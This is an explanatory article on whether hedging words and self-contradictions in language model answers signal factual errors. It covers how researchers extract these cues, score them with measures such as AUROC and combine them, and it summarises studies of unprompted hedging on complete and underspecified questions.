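# Hedging and self-contradiction as signals of error in language model text

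## What the two cues are and what it means for them to signal error

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, or LLMs. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are true, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer has little to go on. Two cues in the text may help. One is what linguists call a hedge, such as "probably" or "I think". The other is a self-contradiction, such as giving two different dates for the same event. Researchers have tried to use both as warning signs, hoping that errors are more common where the cue appears than where it doesn't.

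### Hedges

The linguist George Lakoff gave the word "hedge" its technical sense in *Hedges* (1973), which was about categories with blurred edges rather than doubt. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. Their rankings were fairly stable, with robins first, then eagles, then chickens and ducks, then penguins, and finally bats, which barely matched at all. Lakoff concluded that "a penguin is a bird" is true to a degree. He described such degrees using fuzzy set theory, in which membership in a set can take any value from 0 to 1. He called hedges "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy".

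His first example was "sort of". He judged that a chicken and a penguin are each sort of a bird. A robin isn't, because it is clearly a bird, and a cow isn't, because it is not a bird in any sense. Adding "sort of" to the claim that an animal is a bird therefore makes the claim less true for clear cases and more true for borderline ones, and doesn't change it for animals that aren't birds at all.

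Someone can call a penguin "sort of a bird" without having any doubt about the facts. Lakoff's list of hedges, which he described as far from complete, includes "very", "really" and "strictly speaking", but not "probably" or "perhaps". He discusses doubt only near the end of the paper, where he credits the linguist Robin Lakoff with the observation that a sentence like "I suppose that Harry is coming" makes an assertion and softens it at the same time.

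That aside became the main meaning. According to Viadrina's *Hedging*, an overview of the literature from the German university of that name, later linguists stretched the term to cover anything that loosens a speaker's commitment to a whole statement, such as "perhaps", "seem" or "might". In 1982 Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to one another, proposed splitting hedges into approximators and shields. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, which changes what the sentence claims. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which leaves the claim as it was and changes how far the speaker stands behind it. (Another linguist, Skelton, objected that the split works better for sentences in the abstract than for language in use.)

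The distinction between approximators and shields matters when counting errors. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932. If a model outputs "the bridge opened around 1930", most graders would mark that right, because the approximator "around" widens the range of correct answers. "I think the bridge opened in 1930" is wrong, though the shield "I think" warns the reader that it might be. In what follows, a hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a statement, with shields as the central case. "Epistemic marker" is a wider term for any expression of how sure the writer is, including "certainly".

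Nobody can write a complete list of hedges because, as Viadrina's overview points out, whether an expression is a hedge depends on its context. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review evidence that speakers hedge more with a manager, teacher or parent, and more when the consequences are serious. For example, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is usually a tactful way to say that someone did. Models learned from writing that contains many such hedges, so a "might" in their output could also be politeness. People also disagree about what these words mean. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, they used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

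### Self-contradiction

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, define a self-contradiction as two logically inconsistent sentences that the same model generates for the same context. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was given the same opening line and produced one sentence that put the PlayStation 4 in the eighth generation of the PlayStation series and another that put it in the fourth. The fourth is right. The PlayStation 4 belongs to the eighth generation of game consoles in general, which may be where the mistake came from. A reader who has never heard of the console can still see that one of the sentences must be false.

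The contradiction doesn't show which sentence is false, and both may be. Logicians distinguish contradictories from contraries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* explains. Contradictories can't both be true and can't both be false, like "every swan is white" and "some swan is not white". Contraries, such as conflicting dates, can't both be true but can both be false. In another example from Mündler and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman a birth date in 1955 and, when prompted again, a birth year of 1960. If he was born in any other year, both answers are false. Neither sentence was true in 63.1% of the ChatGPT self-contradictions they annotated. Every other pair must contain at least one false sentence, so at least four in five of the sentences in these pairs were false, and keeping one sentence from each pair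 while dropping the other would be a poor repair.

Only a strict contradiction, in which no possible world makes both sentences true, guarantees that at least one of them is false. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) argued that software needs a looser standard, closer to human intuition, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. By that standard, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. Their examples also include one report that an explosion killed more than 50 civilians and another of 28 confirmed dead "thus far", though both could have been accurate when written. The sentences must also be about the same thing, so two different diameters do not conflict if one belongs to Pluto's moon and the other to Titan. A detector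 that uses the looser standard, or that treats different subjects as the same, will flag some pairs in which both sentences are true.

Even with a perfect detector, self-contradictions and hedges give different kinds of warning. A strict contradiction proves that at least one of the conflicting statements is false but not which one, while a hedge applies to a particular statement without proving whether it is true or false. A model can also be wrong without contradicting itself, for example by repeating the same false date every time.

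### Why anyone reads doubt from text

The most advanced commercial services often don't expose the numbers needed to calculate a model's token probabilities, which are the obvious measure of its uncertainty (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*). An outside user can instead ask the same question many times, with some randomness, and see whether the answers agree, but each extra answer takes more computation. Looking up the facts can also fail, as when Mündler and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions from relevant text online.

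A user can find a hedge, or a contradiction between two sentences, in the one answer they already have. Finding a contradiction between separate answers requires at least one further generation, though Mündler and colleagues compared only two sentences at a time, while other sampling methods compared tens.

Cues that are easy to check for are of little use if they rarely appear. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them for details such as the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer and colleagues report that the version of ChatGPT tested was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge had accompanied a wrong answer, almost nine in ten wrong answers would have had no hedge.

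### Being wrong and being unsure

A hedge can accurately report the model's uncertainty even when it fails as a warning of error. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes the two in a set of definitions.

Take an answer A and sample the model's answer to the same question k more times. Intrinsic confidence is the share of those samples that don't contradict A:

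confidence(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k

This count doesn't depend on wording. If A is "1961", then "August 4, 1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" both agree with it. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to A being true, judging from the wording alone. A response is faithful to the extent that the two numbers match, whether or not A is true. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between them, with the gap averaged over claims if the response makes more than one.

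Suppose someone asks a model which television station first showed an obscure series, and the model names the same wrong station in all ten samples. Its intrinsic confidence is 1. It states the answer without hedging, and readers take it as certain, so its decisiveness is also 1. The response is perfectly faithful but misleads readers. If the model had written "I think it was" (decisiveness 0.6, say), its faithfulness would have dropped to 0.6, but the reader would have been better off. A model may also give the right station while six of ten further samples name other ones. Its confidence is then 0.4, so a hedge is the faithful choice, but a study that scores hedges against errors will count it as a false alarm.

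Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. They think faithfulness is easier to achieve than catching errors, because it requires the wording to match something inside the model rather than the world. They conjecture that models may lack the information to separate all their true answers from their false ones. They also discuss the opposing view that models do represent truth internally and that current methods are too crude to read it out. If that view is right, a hedge could in principle warn of errors that repeated sampling misses. If Yona and colleagues are right, a perfectly faithful hedge will find errors only about as well as intrinsic confidence does.

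Intrinsic confidence is a count of contradictions between a model's repeated answers, so self-contradiction across samples measures the model's uncertainty by definition. Whether hedges also reflect that uncertainty has to be tested, and current models' hedges track their intrinsic confidence only weakly.

### Scoring a cue against errors

To illustrate the measures, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A hedge appears in 12 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones.

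| | Hedge | No hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Right | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

A hedged answer is wrong 63% of the time (12 of 19) and an unhedged one 22% of the time (18 of 81). But 18 of the 30 wrong answers contain no hedge. The 63% also depends on how hard the questions were. If the model had got only 10 of 100 wrong and hedged the same shares of its wrong and right answers, 4 of 13 hedged answers would be wrong, or 31%.

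AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't shift with the error rate in this way. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

With a yes/no cue there are only two possible scores, and so a great many ties. Write w for the share of wrong answers with a hedge and r for the share of right answers with one. The wrong answer ranks as riskier when it has a hedge and the right one doesn't, which has probability w(1 − r). They tie when both have a hedge or neither does, which has probability wr + (1 − w)(1 − r). Adding the first of these to half of the second gives

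AUROC = w(1 − r) + ½[wr + (1 − w)(1 − r)] = 0.5 + (w − r)/2

Here w is 12/30, or 0.4, and r is 7/70, or 0.1, so AUROC is 0.65. The formula also limits how high a rare cue can score. In the news-article test, w could have been at most 7.5/67, about 0.11, so hedging could have scored at most 0.56, even if every hedge had marked an error. For comparison, Yona and colleagues find in their review that graded confidence scores mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

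Suppose a user accepts every unhedged answer and sets the hedged ones aside. Coverage, the share of questions with an accepted answer, is then 81%, and the error rate among accepted answers is 22%, down from 30%. The user also sets aside 7 right answers. If 22% is still too high, hedging alone can't reduce it further, because it doesn't distinguish among the 81 accepted answers.

A graded score allows stricter settings, but they also withhold many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring wrong answers down to 5% of all questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. It then answered about 41 of every 100 questions and got 5 of them wrong, so the error rate among the answers it gave was still about 12%. The loss of right answers was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became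 negligible only at 0.95 and above.

Calibration is a different property from any of these. A score is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so 45% of answers with a score of 0.45 should be correct. A calibrated score can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score.

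Hedges have to be turned into numbers before anyone can check whether they are calibrated. In the invented example, a reader who takes a hedged answer as 37% likely to be right and an unhedged one as 78% likely is almost exactly calibrated. Another reader might take "probably" to mean 70% and a plain statement to mean 95%, and would trust both kinds of answer far too much. The AUROC is 0.65 for both readers because they rank the answers in the same order.

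## How the cues are extracted and combined into a score

Before anyone can work out how often hedged answers are wrong, they need a way to decide which answers contain a hedge. Researchers have used word lists, trained classifiers and other language models for this, and similar tools for contradictions. They then need a rule that turns whatever the tools find into a single number. An invented biography, of the kind a language model might write, shows how much depends on these choices:

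1. Elena Varga was born in Graz in 1931.
2. She probably studied chemistry in Vienna.
3. In 1958 she joined a dye factory in Basel.
4. I think she patented two pigments there.
5. She died in 1990 at the age of 64.

Sentences 2 and 4 contain hedges. Sentences 1 and 5 contradict each other, since someone born in 1931 would have been 58 or 59 in 1990.

### Word lists

The simplest way to find hedges is to compare every word in the text with a fixed list. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, uses a list of 57 hedges, including "may", "around" and "rather". Every match counts, whatever the word means there and even if it is inside a quotation. "Visitors may enter after noon" would therefore count as doubt, although it gives permission, and so would "she chose law rather than medicine". In the biography, this method would find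 "probably" but miss "I think", because the list contains "believe" but not "think". The hedging rate, here the share of sentences with a hedge, would be 0.2 instead of the correct 0.4.

Some lists of hedges include words that normally express certainty. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025), which studies peer reviews from AI conferences, counts "certainly", "surely" and "undoubtedly" as hedges, along with "like", "either" and "shouldnt" (without the apostrophe). Both "should" and "shouldn't" can express a guess ("that shouldn't take long") or give advice ("you shouldn't take these tablets with alcohol"). *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier lists into one of 536 terms, and three reviewers judged whether each term made a statement more certain, less certain or neither. They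 judged that 386 terms add uncertainty, 46 add certainty (such as "definitely") and 104 do neither (such as "atypical"), so treating every term as a sign of doubt would misclassify 28% of the list.

A short list avoids some of these mistakes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses only 12 entries, including "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", tailored to the explanations that models give for moral verdicts. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "appear\*" matches both "appears" and "appeared". A match doesn't count if a negation, such as "not" or "never", comes within the three words before it. Both rules could give wrong results on other kinds of text. The first would count "appeared" in "He appeared in three films" as a hedge, and the second would ignore "may" in "The letter is not signed and may be a copy", because "not" is three words before it.

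Neither the 57-word list nor the 12-entry one can detect doubt expressed in other words. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had LLMs phrase the same answer with different levels of confidence. Both lists would miss two of the resulting sentences, "If memory serves, Ken Noda would have been 20" and one that began "My best guess is". Adding phrases would help with these cases but also cause more false alarms, because hedges, as *A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (2018) points out, are ordinary words used slightly differently.

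One way to account for how a word is used is to train a classifier on labelled sentences. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, gave their classifier each word and its part of speech, and reached a new top score on a standard collection of Wikipedia sentences. Part of speech separates "like" the verb from "like" the preposition, but not the two meanings of "may", which is a modal verb in both. The classifier has to learn that difference from the surrounding words.

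### Extraction and judging by language models

LLMs can use the whole sentence to identify cues, without special training for the task. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) split answers into sentences and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to extract the epistemic markers and put them into a standard form. They checked 300 samples by hand and found that 97% of the extracted items were markers (precision of 0.97) and that the model had missed none (recall of 1.0).

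The text was unusually easy to process, though, because Liu and Cohan had instructed the models that wrote it to answer briefly and to use at most one marker per sentence when unsure. They also discarded any sentence with more than one marker and ignored markers that appeared fewer than ten times. These rules suited their purpose of estimating the average confidence behind each marker. A warning system with the same rules would discard "I'm not sure, but it might have been 1931", even though the doubt there is especially plain.

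Extracting the markers doesn't show how much doubt each one expresses. A judge model can estimate that directly by rating decisiveness. Tao and colleagues reproduce a prompt for this from a 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. It instructs the judge to list the assertions in an answer and rate from 0 to 1 how likely each is to be true, going only by the answer itself. The prompt includes worked examples about an episode of the television series *Criminal Minds*. An answer with "I think" gets 0.8, and one with "I'm not really sure about this", "I think" and "may" gets 0.6. An answer that names "either the first or second episode" becomes two assertions with 0.5 each. The doubt therefore affects the score even though the sentence contains nothing from the 57-word list or the 12-entry one.

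A judge model may be unable to rate the wording alone. If it has learned that a claim is false, it may give the claim a lower number however confidently the claim is worded. Decisiveness would then appear to catch errors better than the wording actually does. Tao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belem and others in which the numbers models assigned to hedges depended heavily on what the models already treated as true. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) averages the ratings of several judge models to even out their individual biases, but averaging can't remove a bias they all share.

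The 2024 prompt gives a decisiveness of 1 to answers that contain no assertion, such as "I don't know which episode you're referring to." Refusals like this therefore rank among the most confident answers unless the analyst removes them.

Long reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, need a different unit of rating. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) have the judge rate each reasoning step as a whole, because they are interested in how the reasoning sounds rather than in the individual facts in it. On short texts, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.884 with people's. That is high, but a correlation doesn't show whether the judge's ratings are right on average. A judge that rated every text exactly 0.2 higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. The shift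 wouldn't affect AUROC, but it would distort the measure of faithfulness.

### Mapping wording to human ratings

Tao and colleagues replaced the judge with a small model that they trained to predict how confident people find a sentence. They first had four LLMs write answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high down to a refusal to answer. This produced 40,000 sentences, of which they sampled 10,000. For each sentence, five paid online workers rated how confident it sounded from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore whether it was true. Every survey included five sentences that experts had already rated, and the researchers rejected surveys whose ratings of those sentences differed too much from the experts' ratings.

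Even so, some of the remaining workers rated refusals 100 when the instructions called for 0. Tao and colleagues therefore used the ratings of workers who consistently gave refusals 0 to set an acceptable range for each level of confidence, one standard deviation either side of the mean. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings fell inside these ranges. The researchers kept the 1,622 sentences with at least three ratings in range as a test set, and used each sentence's average rating as the correct answer.

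The table gives the mean squared error of several methods on this test set. The square root of each value is roughly that method's typical error, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the 2024 decisiveness prompt | 278.4 | 17 points |
| GPT-5, asked simply for a score from 0 to 100 | 183.2 | 14 points |
| Small model trained on the levels the LLMs had aimed for | 85.2 | 9 points |
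| Small model trained on human ratings | 50.7 | 7 points |

The small model is also much faster. Tao and colleagues estimate that it scores the answers to a whole benchmark in about a second, while GPT-5 takes more than ten minutes.

Some of its lead comes from how Tao and colleagues built the test. Their filter removed three-quarters of the ratings, and with them much of the disagreement between people that makes hedges hard to score. They acknowledge that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". The test also penalizes the decisiveness prompt on the 11 sentences from the refusal level, which the prompt scores as 1 and the workers were meant to score as 0. If GPT-5 and the workers followed their instructions, those sentences added about 68 to GPT-5's mean squared error (11 × 100² / 1,622), a quarter of the total.

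The test set also provides little evidence about plain statements, since only 64 of its sentences come from the high-confidence level, against 988 from the moderate one. In one example from Tao and colleagues, the unhedged sentence "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" got ratings from 70 to 85. Another sentence, which began with "I'm positive that", got 85 to 95. So people don't necessarily hear a plain statement as completely certain, and a method that gives every unhedged sentence the top score will overstate how confident such sentences sound.

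### Finding contradictions

A program can look for contradictions within a text by splitting it into claims, pairing them up and classifying each pair. The classifying step usually relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one piece of text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

Splitting sentences into single claims can hide a contradiction. Sentence 5 of the biography makes two claims, that Varga died in 1990 and that she was 64. Each is consistent with a birth in 1931, since she could have died in 1990 at 59, or at 64 in 1995 or 1996. The contradiction appears only when all three claims are combined, so a program that compares single claims in pairs would miss it. A program that compares whole sentences in pairs might detect it, if its classifier can do the arithmetic.

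Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also create a contradiction where the text had none. "Varga was born in 1931 or possibly 1926" expresses doubt. A program that splits it into "Varga was born in 1931" and "Varga was born in 1926" will report a conflict, and if the same system also looks for hedges, it will count the same doubt twice. Small units are still useful because one sentence can contain both true and false information, as Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) note in *SelfCheckGPT*, and a single verdict on such a sentence is too coarse.

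A text with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so 5 claims make 10 pairs, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. More pairs require more computation and produce more false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs and its errors are independent. It would then flag at least one pair in about 10% of texts with 5 consistent claims, and in about 85% of texts with 20.

SelfCheckGPT, the method that Manakul and colleagues introduced, avoids this growth by looking for contradictions between answers instead of within one. It samples N more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with each new answer as a whole. That takes n × N comparisons, so a text twice as long needs only twice as many. In one version, an NLI classifier produces a raw score for each of its three classes. The method ignores the neutral class and calculates

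P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

where z_c is the raw score for contradiction and z_e the one for entailment, meaning that the new answer implies the sentence. Leaving out the neutral class can turn very weak evidence into a high probability. Take raw scores of 6 for neutral, 1 for contradiction and −1 for entailment. With all three classes in the calculation, the probability of contradiction is below 1%. With neutral left out, it is 88%.

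Another version prompts an LLM to say whether the new answer supports the sentence, and counts "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0. "No" is correct both when the new answer contradicts the sentence and when it doesn't mention the matter, so this version measures lack of support more than contradiction. Lack of support can still help find errors, since a detail that appears in only one of many answers may well be invented. Manakul and colleagues tested both versions on Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and found them about equally good at picking out false sentences. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a score ranks errors above correct statements, was 0.93 for both, against 0.73 for random guessing, which was that high because 73% of the sentences contained an error. Less capable models couldn't do the comparison from a prompt, so the prompted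 version needs a good enough LLM.

Corrections need a separate rule, because a program that looks only at pairs of sentences would flag them as contradictions. If the biography went on, "Correction: she was 59 when she died," sentences 1 and 5 would still conflict. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning from evidence to explanations, a judge model reads the whole reasoning trace. It counts "backtracking" steps, which explicitly identify an earlier error and change direction, separately from "unresolved contradictions", which are steps whose claim a later step contradicts without ever acknowledging the conflict. Salimi and colleagues looked through random samples of the judge's output but didn't measure its accuracy systematically.

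Whether the score should count a contradiction that the text later corrects depends on the score's purpose. A user who wants to know whether the final version is right can reasonably ignore a claim that the text has withdrawn. Someone measuring uncertainty would lose evidence by ignoring it, because the change of answer is a sign of uncertainty.

### Counts, rates, averages and maxima

Extraction produces a finding for each sentence or pair of sentences, which the analyst must combine into one score for the whole text. Suppose a perfect classifier gives 1 to the conflicting pair in Varga's biography and 0 to every other pair. The second column of the table shows the effect of adding 15 sentences with no hedges or conflicts.

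| | 5 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged sentences | 2 | 2 |
| Hedging rate | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pairs of sentences | 10 | 190 |
| Mean contradiction score over pairs | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Maximum contradiction score | 1 | 1 |

Longer texts usually contain more hedges, so a simple count partly measures length. Dividing by length corrects for this, but the resulting rate falls when the model adds unrelated sentences, even though its original claims are no more reliable. The score also depends on whether it counts individual hedges or the steps that contain them. Salimi and colleagues count every uncertainty marker in a trace and separately calculate the share of steps with at least one. A step containing "I'm not sure, but it might have been 1931" adds two to the count, but it raises the share no more than a step with a single "might".

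Averaging dilutes a contradiction even faster than it dilutes hedges, because the number of sentence pairs grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Even in the five-sentence text, a mean of 0.1 looks like a low risk, although at least one sentence must be false. The maximum avoids this problem, but a single false alarm can raise it, and false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. The maximum also can't distinguish a text with one contradiction from a text with ten.

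Averaging can also hide doubt about individual sentences. Gani and colleagues average decisiveness over the steps of a trace. If the five sentences about Varga had decisiveness scores of 1, 0.7, 1, 0.8 and 1, the average would be 0.9. For someone who asked only what Varga studied, the 0.7 for sentence 2 would be more useful.

Some scores use a mean and a maximum together. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that compares 16 methods of detecting false output, calculate the SelfCheckGPT-NLI score of a response R as

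score(R) = maxᵢ [ (1/N) Σₙ P(contradiction between rᵢ and Sₙ) ]

where rᵢ is the i-th sentence of the response and Sₙ is the n-th of the N extra answers. The formula averages each sentence's contradiction probability over the samples, then takes the highest average. Suppose the averages for Varga's five sentences are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The score is then 0.8. Because the averaging over samples comes first, a single odd sample has little effect. With 20 samples, it can raise a sentence's average by at most 0.05.

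In the original method, Manakul and colleagues instead scored a passage by taking the mean over its sentences, which would give 0.3 here. Each choice fits what the researchers were trying to predict. Manakul and colleagues compared their score with a human score for each passage, which was also an average over sentences. Li and colleagues label a whole response as either correct or hallucinated, so one bad sentence can decide the label, and a maximum is more likely to reflect that sentence.

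Neither formula compares sentences 1 and 5 with each other. If every extra answer also had Varga born in 1931 and dying in 1990 at 64, the classifier might find no conflict between any sentence and those answers, and the contradiction inside the biography would go undetected.

### Combining several measurements

The hedge-to-verify ratio (HVR), a score for reasoning traces, divides the number of hedges by one plus the number of self-checking phrases. The added one prevents division by zero. Different traces can get the same score, since a trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, and so does a trace with two hedges and no checks.

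Adding measurements in different units requires a common scale. The usual one is the z-score, which is the value minus the average for a collection of texts, divided by the standard deviation. In a hypothetical collection of biographies, the hedging rate has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the maximum contradiction score has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Varga's biography has a hedging rate of 0.4 and a maximum contradiction score of 1, so both z-scores are 2 and the sum is 4.

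A biography with a hedging rate of 0.6 and an average contradiction score would also get 4, although only Varga's is certain to contain an error. Adding the two cues gives them equal weight, whether or not they are equally good signs of error. The total also depends on which collection is used to calculate the averages.

A classifier can instead learn the weights from outputs already marked right or wrong. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's answer, and briefly explain each label. They used experts' labels to determine which of the LLMs' labels were right. They then trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on the answer, on the words in 24,190 of the explanations and tested it on another 6,110. It correctly predicted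 whether the label was right 81.1% of the time.

They also report an F1 score of 0.83, which combines precision and recall. It is unclear what this score refers to, because the abstract presents the recall of 0.854 as the share of wrong labels caught, while the results section presents it as the share of right labels kept. The test may also be easier than predicting errors on new remarks, because the researchers split the explanations at random, and two models' explanations of the same classroom remark could end up on opposite sides of the split.

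Hedges may have contributed little to the classifier. Ahtisham and colleagues list the words that best distinguished right labels from wrong ones, and most relate to the task. For the label "restating", "verbatim" and "repeats" pointed to a right label and "clarify" to a wrong one. A classifier that relies on such words would probably be of little use for biographies. The researchers also removed common English words before training, and some standard lists of such words include "may", "might" and "could". In a separate count, they found more tentative words per 100 words in the explanations of wrong labels. The classifier's accuracy shows that the explanations contain clues to errors, but not that hedging is the main one.

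A classifier could take both hedges and contradictions as inputs and learn from labelled errors how much weight to give each. No established score seems to do this. Salimi and colleagues measure both cues in the same reasoning traces but report them separately. They also describe an earlier method, IBE-Eval, which Dalal and others published in 2024. It scores explanations on consistency, parsimony, coherence and uncertainty, and estimates uncertainty from wording. It assesses explanations for causes that a question supplies, rather than finding false statements in ordinary answers.

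## Studies of unprompted hedging in ordinary answers

In many experiments on hedging, researchers tell the model to say how sure it is. People asking everyday questions seldom do that, so the useful measurements for them are how often a model hedges unprompted and how often those hedged answers are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Wrong with Confidence*.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

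Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses before they scored any answers, so they couldn't pick hypotheses to fit the results. One hypothesis was that models still sound confident when they are wrong. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each question came in a complete form and an underspecified form that lacked a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They told the models to answer accurately and concisely, and didn't mention confidence.

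Two of the researchers then coded the wording of each answer as hedged, qualified or assertive. Hedged answers used phrases such as "I think" and "might", and assertive answers used words such as "definitely". Qualified answers were plain statements, including those with "likely" or "generally". Replies that only declined to answer or asked for the missing detail didn't count as answers.

The percentages that Sadi and colleagues report work out to roughly these counts, with both forms of question together:

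| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 128 | 390 | 518 |
| Right | 72 | 579 | 651 |
| Total | 200 | 969 | 1,169 |

Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were about 2.5 times as high in wrong answers (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9).

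Hedging is still a poor warning of error, though. The formula for a yes/no cue gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2, or about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, using all three levels of wording. The third level apparently lowered the AUROC slightly, which would happen if words like "definitely" were a little more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A user who set aside every hedged answer would lose 17% of the answers, and the error rate among the rest would fall only from 44% to 40%.

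This is largely because hedges were rare. Only a quarter of the wrong answers contained one, so AUROC couldn't have exceeded 0.62 even if no right answer had been hedged. Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged only 17.5%. Gemma 4's hedges aren't necessarily more informative, though, since it may also have hedged more when it was right.

### Questions with a missing detail

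The underspecified questions are a useful test because a model has to guess what the question is about in order to answer it. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these questions. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. Errors were also more common on the underspecified form in the 469 cases where the same model answered both forms of a question, a comparison that controls for differences in which questions the models answered. In 97 of these cases the model got only the complete form right, and in 20 it got only the underspecified form right.

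The wrong guesses sounded much like other wrong answers. Hedges appeared in 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions and 27.3% of wrong answers to underspecified ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but a real one can't be ruled out, since a rough calculation that ignores the repeated questions allows anything from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. Among right answers, the share with a hedge doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%.

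Hedging therefore increased when the detail was missing, from about 14% of all answers to 22%. But a hedge on a lucky guess is a false alarm when the aim is to find errors, even if it faithfully expresses uncertainty. The yes/no formula gives an AUROC of about 0.57 for the complete questions and 0.55 for the underspecified ones. Unhedged answers to underspecified questions were wrong almost half the time.

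A model could also warn the reader by stating its assumption, as in "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache." Sadi and colleagues searched the answers for set phrases like this and found that only 5.7% stated an assumption or noted the missing context. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports much higher rates of a similar behaviour. Between 42% (Phi) and 70% (Claude) of wrong answers to unanswerable questions explicitly mentioned the underlying problem.

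Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. If clarification requests and refusals are added to the 5.7%, about 37% of all replies to the underspecified questions in *Wrong with Confidence* signalled a problem. The studies also used different models, and a question with no answer may be easier to spot than one with a missing name. The higher rates cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how well such remarks separate wrong answers from right ones.

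### How far to trust the labels

The two raters agreed poorly at first on how to code hedges. Sadi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.498 on the answers that both raters had coded for wording. The raters then reread their definitions and scored the wording again, as the registered plan allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0.

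Perfect agreement shows that both raters were now applying the same rule, but not that the rule captures doubt. The rule put "it was likely 1931" at the same level as "it was 1931". A broader definition would have found more hedges in both right and wrong answers, and could have raised or lowered AUROC.

The two raters who labelled correctness agreed closely (kappa of 0.853), but both mistakenly marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies with help from an AI model and relabelled 247 as abstentions. The correction makes sense, because a reply like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" makes no claim that could be false. It also has a large effect on the result. If all 247 had stayed as wrong answers with a hedge, hedges would have appeared in about 49% of wrong answers, and AUROC would have been about 0.69. The weak result therefore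 applies only to answers that make a claim, and excludes the replies that expressed doubt most plainly.

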